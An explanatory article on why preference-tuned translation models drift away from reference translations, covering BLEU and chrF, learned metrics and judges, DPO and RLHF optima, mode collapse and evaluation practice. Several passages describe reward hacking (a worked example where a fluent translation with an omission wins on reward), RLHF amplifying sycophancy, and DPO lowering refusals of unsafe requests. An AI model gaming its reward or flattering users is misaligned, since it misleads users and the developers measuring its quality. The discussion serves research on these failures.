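# When reference metrics and preference judgments disagree: reading the drift of post-trained language models

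## Reference metrics, preference judgments and post-training

Developers can measure how well a language model writes in two broad ways. They can compare each output with a reference text that a person produced for the same task, such as a professional translation of the same sentence. They can also ask a human or automatic judge how good an output is, or which of two outputs is better. The two measures often disagree after preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from judgments about which of two outputs is better. The model's outputs then match the references less closely than before tuning, but judges like them more.

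*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's translation service, trained the same 120-billion-parameter model in several ways to translate English into Hindi. The references were human corrections of an older system's output. A version trained to imitate such corrections scored 45.8 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference on a scale of 0 to 100, up from 37.4 before training. A version trained on preference pairs, each made up of a corrected translation and the uncorrected one, scored 36.4. A second language model checked the translations on seven points, including terminology, style, accuracy and fluency. The share of segments that passed all seven checks rose by 1.8 percentage points for the imitating model and by 14.9 for the preference-tuned one. Professional translators applied the same checks to 2,000 segments and found a rise of 13.8 points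 for the preference-tuned model.

Such a gap has three possible explanations. The text may have improved in ways that the references do not capture. The judge may be biased toward some feature that readers value less. Or the model may have learned reward hacking, which means raising its reward, the score that training pushes upward, by exploiting errors in that score instead of writing better.

All three can hold for one model, and the Amazon case shows why a single verdict is risky. The company's style guide calls for conversational transliterations such as एंटर for "enter", while the references use the formal दर्ज. A translation that follows the guide therefore improves but overlaps less with the references. But the tuned model also simplified where it should not have, and its pass rate on accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the automatic judge and by 3.5 according to the translators.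 The automatic judge and the translators agreed on the direction of the main changes but not on their size. For fluency, the automatic judge reported a gain of 16.5 points and the translators reported a gain of 37.3.

### String metrics, worked on one sentence

BLEU measures overlap between strings of words or characters, not similarity of meaning. *From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives several English renderings of a Chinese subtitle line about history repeating itself. A literal one reads "Although history may repeat itself, humans cannot return to the past." A freer one begins "History often echoes," and continues "yet there's no way for us to turn back the clock." If a translator's reference were "History may repeat itself, but people cannot return to the past," the overlaps, ignoring capitals and punctuation, would be as follows.

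| Sequences of the output that also occur in the reference | Literal | Idiomatic |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 of 11 | 3 of 14 |
| Two words | 7 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Three words | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Four words | 3 of 8 | 0 of 11 |
| Six letters, spaces removed | 33 of 52 | 2 of 50 |

The first four rows are BLEU's raw material. Each gives a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-word sequences (n-grams) that the reference contains. A sequence earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so an output gains nothing by repeating "the". *BLEUBERI* (2025) gives the usual formula:

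BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), for n = 1 to 4

With equal weights wₙ of one quarter, the second factor is the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference's length and c the output's. The literal rendering has the same length as the reference and scores (9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 × 3/8)^¼ ≈ 0.59, or 59 on the usual scale. The idiomatic rendering scores zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, so one such sentence lowers the overall score without reducing it to zero.

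Another string metric, chrF, compares sequences of one to six characters. It computes precision and also recall, the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains. It averages each over the six lengths and combines the averages, P and R, as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. Because it compares characters rather than whole words, chrF gives partial credit for "turn" when the reference has "return". The literal rendering still scores higher, at about 76 compared with about 26 for the idiomatic one.

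That order depends entirely on the reference. If the translator had written "History echoes, but nobody can turn back the clock", both metrics would have favoured the idiomatic version. Cui and colleagues had a language model score the renderings for vividness out of 100, and it gave the literal one 82 and the idiomatic one 92. Vividness suits subtitles but not translations for a court. The same study measured how freely human translators work in each field by translating their texts back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. For English to German, the overlap was 15.0 BLEU for film and television subtitles and 27.6 for one collection of European legislation.

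### Learned metrics, quality estimation and judges

Learned metrics are designed to capture meaning. Most are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard ones. COMET-22 turns the source, the output and the reference into numerical representations and predicts a quality score from them. CometKiwi does the same without the reference, an approach called quality estimation (QE). A QE score cannot fall merely because an output departs from the reference's wording. BERTScore falls between string metrics and learned metrics. It matches words in the output and reference by the similarity of their representations in a pretrained network, without using human ratings.

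An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess an output. The Tencent Hunyuan Team built one for *Hy-MT3* (2026), a family of translation models. The judge receives the source, the translation, the instructions the translator had to follow and, optionally, a reference. It lists each error with its type and severity, then scores the translation from 0 to 100.

Every measure in the table below sees the output. They differ in what else they see and in what shaped them.

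| Measure | Sees the source? | Sees a reference? | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | No | Yes | Nothing; each is a formula |
| BERTScore | No | Yes | General text, no quality ratings |
| COMET-22 | Yes | Yes | Human ratings of translations |
| CometKiwi | Yes | No | The same ratings as COMET-22 |
| xCOMET, MetricX-24 | Yes | Optional | Human ratings, including marked errors |
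| LLM judge | Yes | Optional | General text and its own post-training |

A judge can also compare two outputs directly. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, which depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) had four bilingual speakers rate 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations, each pair containing one translation from a model before preference tuning and one from the same model afterwards. They report win ratios of 77.8% for the tuned model and 62.5% for the original. These sum to more than 100% because 40.3% of the pairs were ties, and each tie counted as a win for both. The tuned model won 37.5% of all pairs outright and lost 22.2%. Its win rate is therefore 63% if ties are excluded, or 58% if each tie counts as half a win. The tuned model leads under all of these conventions, but readers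 who see only the 78% figure will think its lead is much larger than it is.

Pairwise judgments can be used to produce translations as well as to evaluate them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generate a pool of candidate translations, have language models compare them in pairs in a round-robin vote, and submit the winner. A similar judge would be poorly suited to evaluating that system, because it would be assessing translations that the same kind of judge had selected.

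### From supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Any training after that is called post-training, and for translation it usually has two stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers give the model source texts with reference translations and train it to make each reference more probable, word by word. Training minimises −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the reference y given the source x. SFT therefore directly trains the model to produce the kind of text that BLEU rewards. It also makes the model's quality depend on that of its references, which is why Xu and colleagues wanted an alternative.

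The second stage is preference tuning, which replaces "write this" with "this one is better than that one". Three methods matter most here.

**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the oldest of them. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) points out that such a reward model is basically a metric that works without references. A QE metric can replace the reward model, and often does in translation.

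**DPO**, direct preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. It works on a fixed set of triples: a source x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻. It compares the model π with a frozen copy of its starting state, π₀, and minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. (The literature calls π₀ the "reference model", which has nothing to do with reference texts.) The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. As Dhaipule and colleagues stress, it sets only this relative change, so both outputs may become less probable.

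**CPO**, contrastive preference optimisation, is Xu and colleagues' variant of DPO for translation. It drops DPO's frozen copy of the model, which saves memory and time, and adds the SFT loss on the preferred output, which keeps the model close to the preferred texts. The preferences came almost entirely from metrics. For each source sentence, the team took the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by their own fine-tuned model, and scored all three with two learned, reference-free metrics. The highest-scoring translation became the preferred output and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, so the human reference could be rejected.

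The result is the classic example of the gap. On average over five directions out of English, BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03, while the KIWI-XXL score rose from 82.66 to 85.74. That rise proves little by itself, because KIWI-XXL was one of the two metrics used to choose the training data. The human ratings carry more weight. On a scale from 0 to 6, the rating for the Chinese-to-English sample rose from 4.86 to 5.16, while BLEU for that direction fell from 25.46 to 23.23. But the human ratings covered only one of the ten directions, and not those where the gap was widest. Averaged over the five directions into English, BLEU hardly moved (35.82 to 35.45).

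More recent work shows the same pattern with other training signals. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, a 2026 paper on translation with reinforcement learning, reports lower BLEU than its supervised baselines and attributes this to a reward made up of COMET and LLM judges, without BLEU. But BLEU does not always fall. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (2024), DPO-style tuning on a QE model's preferences raised BLEU for every language tested except Hindi, which lost 0.4 points while its neural metric scores improved.

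### Human yardsticks and the WMT campaigns

Translation researchers settle disputes between metrics by asking trained people to find errors, usually under one of two protocols. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), annotators mark each faulty span and give it a category and a severity. A minor error usually subtracts 1 point and a major error 5, so a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. In ESA (Error Span Annotation), annotators mark spans and severities without categories, then choose a score from 0 to 100 on a slider, with guidance that 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. MQM scores are easier to trace to specific errors, but ESA scores can also reflect an overall impression that a list of errors would not capture.

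Such ratings are expensive, and most fields have few of them. Translation has a steady supply thanks to WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which has run every year since 2006. Its organisers choose fresh source texts, commission professional translations and invite research groups to submit systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that they evaluated 60 systems in 2025, with professional annotators using ESA for most of the human-rated language pairs and MQM for two. They released the outputs, sources, references and human judgments. A parallel WMT task then ran dozens of automatic metrics on the same translations and compared their scores with the human ratings. Anyone can therefore look up a single sentence's reference translation, a system's translation of it, and the metric scores and human rating for that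 translation.

The annotators also rate the human reference as if it were another system, as Kim, Park and Kim (2026) emphasise in *REBEAL*, so the quality of the reference can be measured. Summarisation and open-ended chat have no comparable record, and a chat prompt rarely constrains the right answer as tightly as a source text constrains its translation.

The plans for the 2026 campaign (WMT, 2026) departed from earlier ones by encouraging translators to post-edit machine output and leaving many language pairs without any human reference. When a reference is post-edited, a string metric partly measures closeness to the machine translation that the editor started from. Amazon's team had the same difficulty with its Hindi corrections.

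## Why preference tuning moves text away from references

In the Amazon experiment, BLEU rose after SFT and fell slightly after preference tuning. SFT raises the probability of the references themselves, while preference tuning raises a reward, so it brings the text closer to the references only if resembling them earns reward.

### Two objectives

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe SFT as minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p‖q) is the average of log[p(y)/q(y)] over outputs y drawn from p, and equals zero only when p and q are identical. For SFT, p is the distribution of the references and q is the model's distribution. A model that fitted p perfectly would produce each translation as often as human translators do.

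RLHF maximises a different quantity:

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for output y, and E averages it over the outputs that the model π generates. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀, the model before preference tuning, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the texts on which the reward is accurate, and it preserves variety. No reference text appears in the expression, though one may influence r.

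The best possible π has a simple form. Fix a source x and treat the probability of each output as a free number, with the numbers summing to 1. Raising π(y) slightly changes the objective at the rate r(x,y) − β(log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + 1). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every output, because otherwise shifting probability from one output to another would still bring a gain. Solving for π gives

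π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the original model. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

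DPO is another method for seeking the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a rater prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), the standard Bradley–Terry model. They use the formula for π\* to write each reward in terms of log[π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, which gives the DPO loss, with the same β.

### How overlap changes as the reward gains weight

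Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty and a stronger pull from the reward. Write πₜ for the optimum at t and Eₜ for an average over its outputs. Because Z is the sum of π₀ · exp(t·r), the derivative of log Z with respect to t is Eₜ[r], the current mean reward. The probability of each output therefore changes at the rate

dπₜ(y)/dt = πₜ(y) · (r(y) − Eₜ[r])

An output gains probability when its reward is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Now let s(y) be any other score, such as overlap with a reference. Multiplying both sides by s(y) and summing over outputs gives

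dEₜ[s]/dt = Eₜ[s·r] − Eₜ[s] · Eₜ[r] = Covₜ(s, r)

The mean of any score s thus changes with t at a rate equal to the score's covariance with the reward. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this identity to track how fast a tilt moves probability onto hard cases. Mean overlap therefore falls exactly when higher reward goes with lower overlap among the model's current outputs. If s is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, so the mean reward never falls as t grows.

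The relevant covariance is among different outputs for the same source. Easy sentences tend to get both high overlap and high reward, so a correlation computed across a test set, with one output per sentence, can be positive even when the two scores correlate negatively among the possible translations of each sentence. The identity also requires a score computed separately for each output. Corpus BLEU is not an average of such scores, but it pools n-gram counts that are computed for each output, and the identity applies to each of those counts.

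Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version for a jump of any size, in which the total change in the mean of s equals the covariance of s with exp(r/β) under the original model, divided by Z. Sycophancy here means agreement with a user's false belief. They tested whether the sign of the relation between agreement and reward predicts real behaviour. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then sampled N answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher mean reward and less common on the others.

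That test used selection among outputs, with no further training. Shapira and colleagues prove that best-of-N selection follows a similar covariance rule, with a power of each output's reward rank in place of the exponential. A translation system that picks its output from a pool can therefore drift from the references without any change to the model's weights.

### A worked example with four translations

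Suppose a model can translate a sentence in only four ways. The numbers below are invented. True quality is the score an ideal human assessment would give, and the reward is the score used in training.

| Candidate | Overlap | Reward | True quality | Probability at 1/β = 0 | At 1/β = 1 | At 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Idiomatic | 0.30 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
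| Garbled | 0.20 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| Fluent, with an omission | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The probabilities at 1/β = 0 are those of the original model. Each of the others is the original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. At 1/β = 1, the idiomatic translation has a weight of 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 out of a total of 1.737, which gives a probability of 0.47. Averaging over the candidates gives the following.

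| | 1/β = 0 | 1/β = 1 | 1/β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 0.395 | 0.352 | 0.279 |
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| Mean true quality | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| KL from the original model | 0 | 0.26 | 1.06 |

Overlap falls and reward rises throughout. Quality rises at first, as the idiomatic translation displaces the literal and garbled ones. It peaks just above 1/β = 1, then falls as the translation with the omission takes over. A developer who saw only overlap and reward would see the same pattern during the improvement before the peak and the reward hacking after it.

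Overlap falls because its covariance with reward is negative at all three settings (−0.011, −0.057 and −0.017). The covariance between quality and reward starts at 0.13 but has fallen to −0.06 by 1/β = 3. Shapira and colleagues point out that such reversals can happen when a few rare outputs have very high rewards, because the exponential gives those outputs more and more weight. The omission starts at a probability of 0.10, so a small sample from the original model might not contain it.

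Mean overlap falls slowly at first because tuning also makes the garbled translation less likely. That translation has both low reward and low overlap, so reducing its probability raises the average. It contributes +0.049 to the initial covariance, while the other three candidates together contribute −0.060. If the original model produced garbled text with probability 0.4 and the literal translation with probability 0.2, mean overlap would rise from 0.315 to 0.322 at 1/β = 0.5 before falling to 0.314 at 1/β = 1. A weak model can thus gain overlap early in tuning, which is one possible reason BLEU rose for most languages in the 2024 experiments with Direct Quality Optimization.

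The optimum and the covariance identity follow mathematically from the objective for any model and any reward. The sign of the covariance has to be measured, and it can differ between language pairs, domains and rewards. A developer can estimate it by sampling several translations of each source from the model before tuning, scoring each translation for overlap and reward, computing the covariance for each source, and averaging over the sources.

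### One reference and a narrower range of outputs

A reference is usually one of many valid translations. Suppose translators would render a sentence in one of three equally good ways, choosing them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the reference comes from a randomly chosen translator. A model that chooses the three versions at the same rates matches the reference with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always gives the most common version matches with probability 0.50, and one that always gives the rarest matches with probability 0.20, though all three models translate equally well. Narrowing a model's range of outputs can therefore raise or lower its overlap with the reference, depending on how often translators choose the wording it settles on.

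The optimum tends to be narrow when the penalty is weak. For two outputs a and b, the constant Z cancels and leaves

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two conclusions from this ratio. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β = 0.001, their example of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Second, when two outputs earn the same reward, their ratio is the same as in the original model, so a valid but rare translation stays just as rare relative to a common one.

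*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output the original model could produce keeps some probability. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, since an output with one chance in 22,000 still has some probability, but a user will hardly ever see it. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, only the outputs with the highest reward survive, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term merely opposes.

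Researchers often call this kind of training "mode-seeking". Maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π‖π\*), which heavily penalises outputs that are improbable under π\* but lets the model miss some of the probable ones. SFT minimises a divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a translation that a person wrote. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because π\* itself may be concentrated on a few outputs, in which case even a model that matched it perfectly would produce a narrow range of outputs.

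Much of the narrowing happens before preference tuning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation but not translation, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The "Think" models were trained on reasoning from two other models, while the "Instruct" models were trained on a broader mix of sources.

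| Change in diversity of meaning, as % of the base model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The effect of DPO thus depended on how much variety remained after SFT. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a developer has to compare the tuned model with the SFT checkpoint, because a comparison with the base model also includes the effect of SFT.

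Variety of meaning and variety of wording can also move in opposite directions. When the Think models wrote stories, measured variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among only the correct outputs on tasks with checkable answers. Among these outputs, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

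Narrowing can be extreme in tasks that call for varied output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose uniformly among options gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The full distribution is also useful in translation, even though a user usually wants just one good output. Korbak and colleagues argue that it shows how uncertain the model is. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also relies on it, because the method samples many translations from it and keeps the one that agrees best with the others.

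### A taste for typical phrasing

Raters may also push a model towards conventional wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π₀(y|x)

plus a noise term that does not depend on y. Here r_true is the real usefulness of the output, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model already finds probable. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

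π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the original distribution as lowering the sampling temperature does. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proves this equivalence in general. Among equally useful outputs, sharpening shifts probability toward the more typical ones. If the base model gives two such outputs probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, their ratio grows from 1.3 at γ = 1 to 4.2 at γ = 5.

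Sharpening can raise or lower overlap. In the four-candidate example, the literal translation is the most probable and has the highest overlap, so raising the original probabilities to the power γ = 2, with no other reward, increases mean overlap from 0.395 to 0.445. If the idiomatic translation had been the most probable, strong sharpening would have lowered mean overlap towards 0.30.

The formula is a theorem, but α has to be estimated from data. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. Responses that are equally correct can still differ in quality. Clear prose may be both more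 probable under a base model and more helpful, so part of α may reflect a merit that raters were right to reward. The estimates also use log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole output, so they do not give γ directly.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cast some doubt on how much typicality explains at the preference stage. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at each stage of training, and measured how predictable each family's stories were to the other family's base model. After SFT, the stories were 9.2% less surprising per token in one family and 24.9% less in the other. After DPO, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure SFT accounted for the whole increase in predictability. DPO still changed the style, since its stories were more predictable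 than the SFT ones to each family's own final model. When the same models judged which story was better, training barely increased their preference for predictable stories. These judges were small models, though, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied human raters.

More predictable text is not necessarily closer to human writing. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the openings of human texts and compared continuations of similar length. For each word, they measured the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a large collection of text published before 2023, then averaged these lengths. In all five kinds of writing they tested, from news to fiction, the human continuations had the highest average, followed by the base models and then the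 post-trained models. They compared each continuation with a whole corpus, so the unusual choices of one reference writer cannot explain the result. But "post-trained" covers SFT as well as preference tuning, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### When preferred texts become less probable

DPO can move a model away from the texts that its training data marks as better. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The loss falls as intended, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred responses. For example, if the preferred response drops from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss still falls because the preferred response, once equally likely, is now five times as likely as the rejected one. The 0.14 of probability that they lost goes to other outputs, about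 which the pair contains no information. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both probabilities also fall on test data.

Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update as raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. Both changes pass through the same network weights, however. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the weights would have to move to raise each one fastest. A small DPO step moves the weights along g⁺ − g⁻, which changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

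‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻

The preferred response loses probability when the two responses are so similar that the second term exceeds the first. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score of this form from the network's internal representations and find that it identifies the training pairs that cause the most displacement.

Whether displacement does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues trained small models on single prompts with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and variants such as "yes" gained. That change is harmless to a reader, but it would lower the score on any case-sensitive string metric. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the answers that gained included "Yes". In a more realistic experiment, training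 Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented this, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss, as CPO does.

These experiments did not include translation, but one cause of displacement in the theory is similarity between the two texts in a pair. Two translations of one sentence usually share most of their words, especially when one is a corrected version of the other, as in Amazon's pairs. If the preferred text is also the reference, displacement directly lowers the reference's probability.

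The probability of a preferred text can fall even when training has not failed. Under the formula for the optimum, an output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 0.55 in the four-candidate example at 1/β = 1. The literal translation, with a reward of 0, would usually be preferred to the garbled one, but its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.23 because two other candidates have higher rewards. A developer has to look at the outputs that replaced the preferred text to distinguish this from harmful displacement.

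### Where real training departs from the optimum

The theorems assume a model that can assign any probability to any output and is trained until it can't improve further. When Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy back to raters, they also assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that earns reward on one source can alter the translation of another, even if the reward doesn't favor that alteration. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and its loss does little to constrain outputs unlike those in the data.

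Training may also stall. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the training signal becomes very weak on prompts where the reward, including the KL penalty, hardly varies among the model's outputs. If a metric scores every translation of a sentence nearly the same, the model may barely change on that sentence however long it trains.

Not every method uses the objective behind the formula. CPO has no frozen copy π₀, so the formula does not describe its optimum. The reinforcement learning stage of the Olmo 3 models had no KL penalty. With β = 0, the model should produce only the outputs with the highest reward, yet the diversity of the Think models rose slightly at that stage. Developers who use a penalty often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024). The β in a configuration file may then be a poor measure of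 how far the model moved, so the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point is the better figure to record.

That figure also helps detect drift that the reward does not explain. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* explains that the tilted distributions reach the highest possible reward for any given KL divergence. In the four-candidate example, a mean reward of 0.81 requires a divergence of only 0.26. If a training run reached the same reward with a divergence of 1, most of its movement would not have increased the reward, and the covariance between reward and overlap could not predict how that movement changed the text.

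## Measuring the gap before explaining it

A gap exists only if judges prefer the same outputs that overlap less with the references. Published results that look like a gap sometimes meet only one of these two conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to translate Tibetan into Chinese. Reinforcement learning gave a BLEU score of 45.2 and supervised fine-tuning gave 60.1, but the paper calls the quality of the reinforcement learning model competitive despite its lower BLEU. However, an LLM judge preferred the supervised model's translation in 59.2% of cases and the reinforcement learning model's in only 33.5%. Both measures favour the supervised model, so this result does not show a gap.

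InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred its outputs to those of its base model, GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons, while its BLEU score for French-to-English translation was lower. But people were comparing answers to customers' prompts, most of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The study did not ask them to compare the translations that BLEU had scored.

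### The same model, before and after

The baseline must be the exact checkpoint from which preference tuning started. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a model for English and eight Indian languages, and their first baseline was a different checkpoint from the same supervised training. Against that checkpoint, chrF on cross-lingual summaries appeared to fall by 10.87 points, but it rose by 5.81 against the right one. The team could not detect the mistake from the baseline's scores, because nearly all of them had matched earlier records. They found the mistake from the logged path of the model file.

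Both checkpoints should translate the same segments, and their scores should be compared segment by segment. Some segments are hard for every model, and pairing removes the variation this causes. Suppose that chrF has a standard deviation of 20 points across segments for each model and that the two models' scores correlate at 0.9. Over 1,000 segments, the standard error of the difference is 0.28 points with pairing and 0.89 without it. A 1-point drop is therefore clear with pairing but could easily be noise without it.

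Developers usually test a difference in corpus BLEU with a paired bootstrap, because corpus BLEU is not an average of segment scores. They draw segments at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set. They then score both models on that sample and record the difference. After a thousand or more draws, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms a confidence interval. If the segments come from long documents, drawing whole documents is safer, because a model tends to repeat its choices within a document. The interval reflects the choice of test segments but not random variation between training runs. Raj and colleagues trained each main version with a single random seed, so their results do not show how much a second run would differ.

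Lavie and colleagues used the systems in the 2025 WMT campaign to work out how large a metric difference usually has to be to count as significant. For 80% confidence that a bootstrap test would find the difference significant, it had to be 0.87 for BLEU, 0.66 for chrF and 0.0041 for COMET-22, which runs roughly from 0 to 1. For 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly in the same direction, the BLEU difference had to be 3.0. These figures help readers judge a published table but do not replace a test. The 3.0 figure is of little use for a preference-tuned model, because it depends on BLEU and people usually agreeing on how systems rank.

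### The same scorer and the same prompt

BLEU depends on how the scoring program splits text into words. Lavie and colleagues used the default tokeniser of SacreBLEU, a standard scoring program, for most languages and separate tokenisers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With the wrong tokeniser, a whole Chinese clause can count as one word. Punctuation can also lower the score. If tuning has taught a model to write curly quotation marks and the references use straight ones, every quotation loses matches. A developer can normalise the punctuation in both the outputs and the references, then score again to see how much of the fall in BLEU disappears.

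The prompt can matter more than either. OpenAI scored its models on 1,500 French sentences, once with only an instruction to translate and once with 15 example translations in the prompt.

| BLEU, French to English | GPT-3 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion parameters, no examples | 34.99 | 33.25 | 25.22 | 30.41 |
| 6 billion parameters, 15 examples | 35.49 | 31.76 | 29.96 | 33.56 |
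| 175 billion parameters, no examples | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| 175 billion parameters, 15 examples | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |

For the smaller model, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 8.0 points relative to SFT without examples in the prompt, but by only 1.8 with them. Much of the 8.0-point fall probably came from how the model responded to a bare instruction, since it could still translate in a style closer to the references when given examples. The larger model lost 12.7 points without examples and 8.5 with them, so the lack of examples does not explain most of its fall. OpenAI gave no error bars for these scores because its scoring software did not report them.

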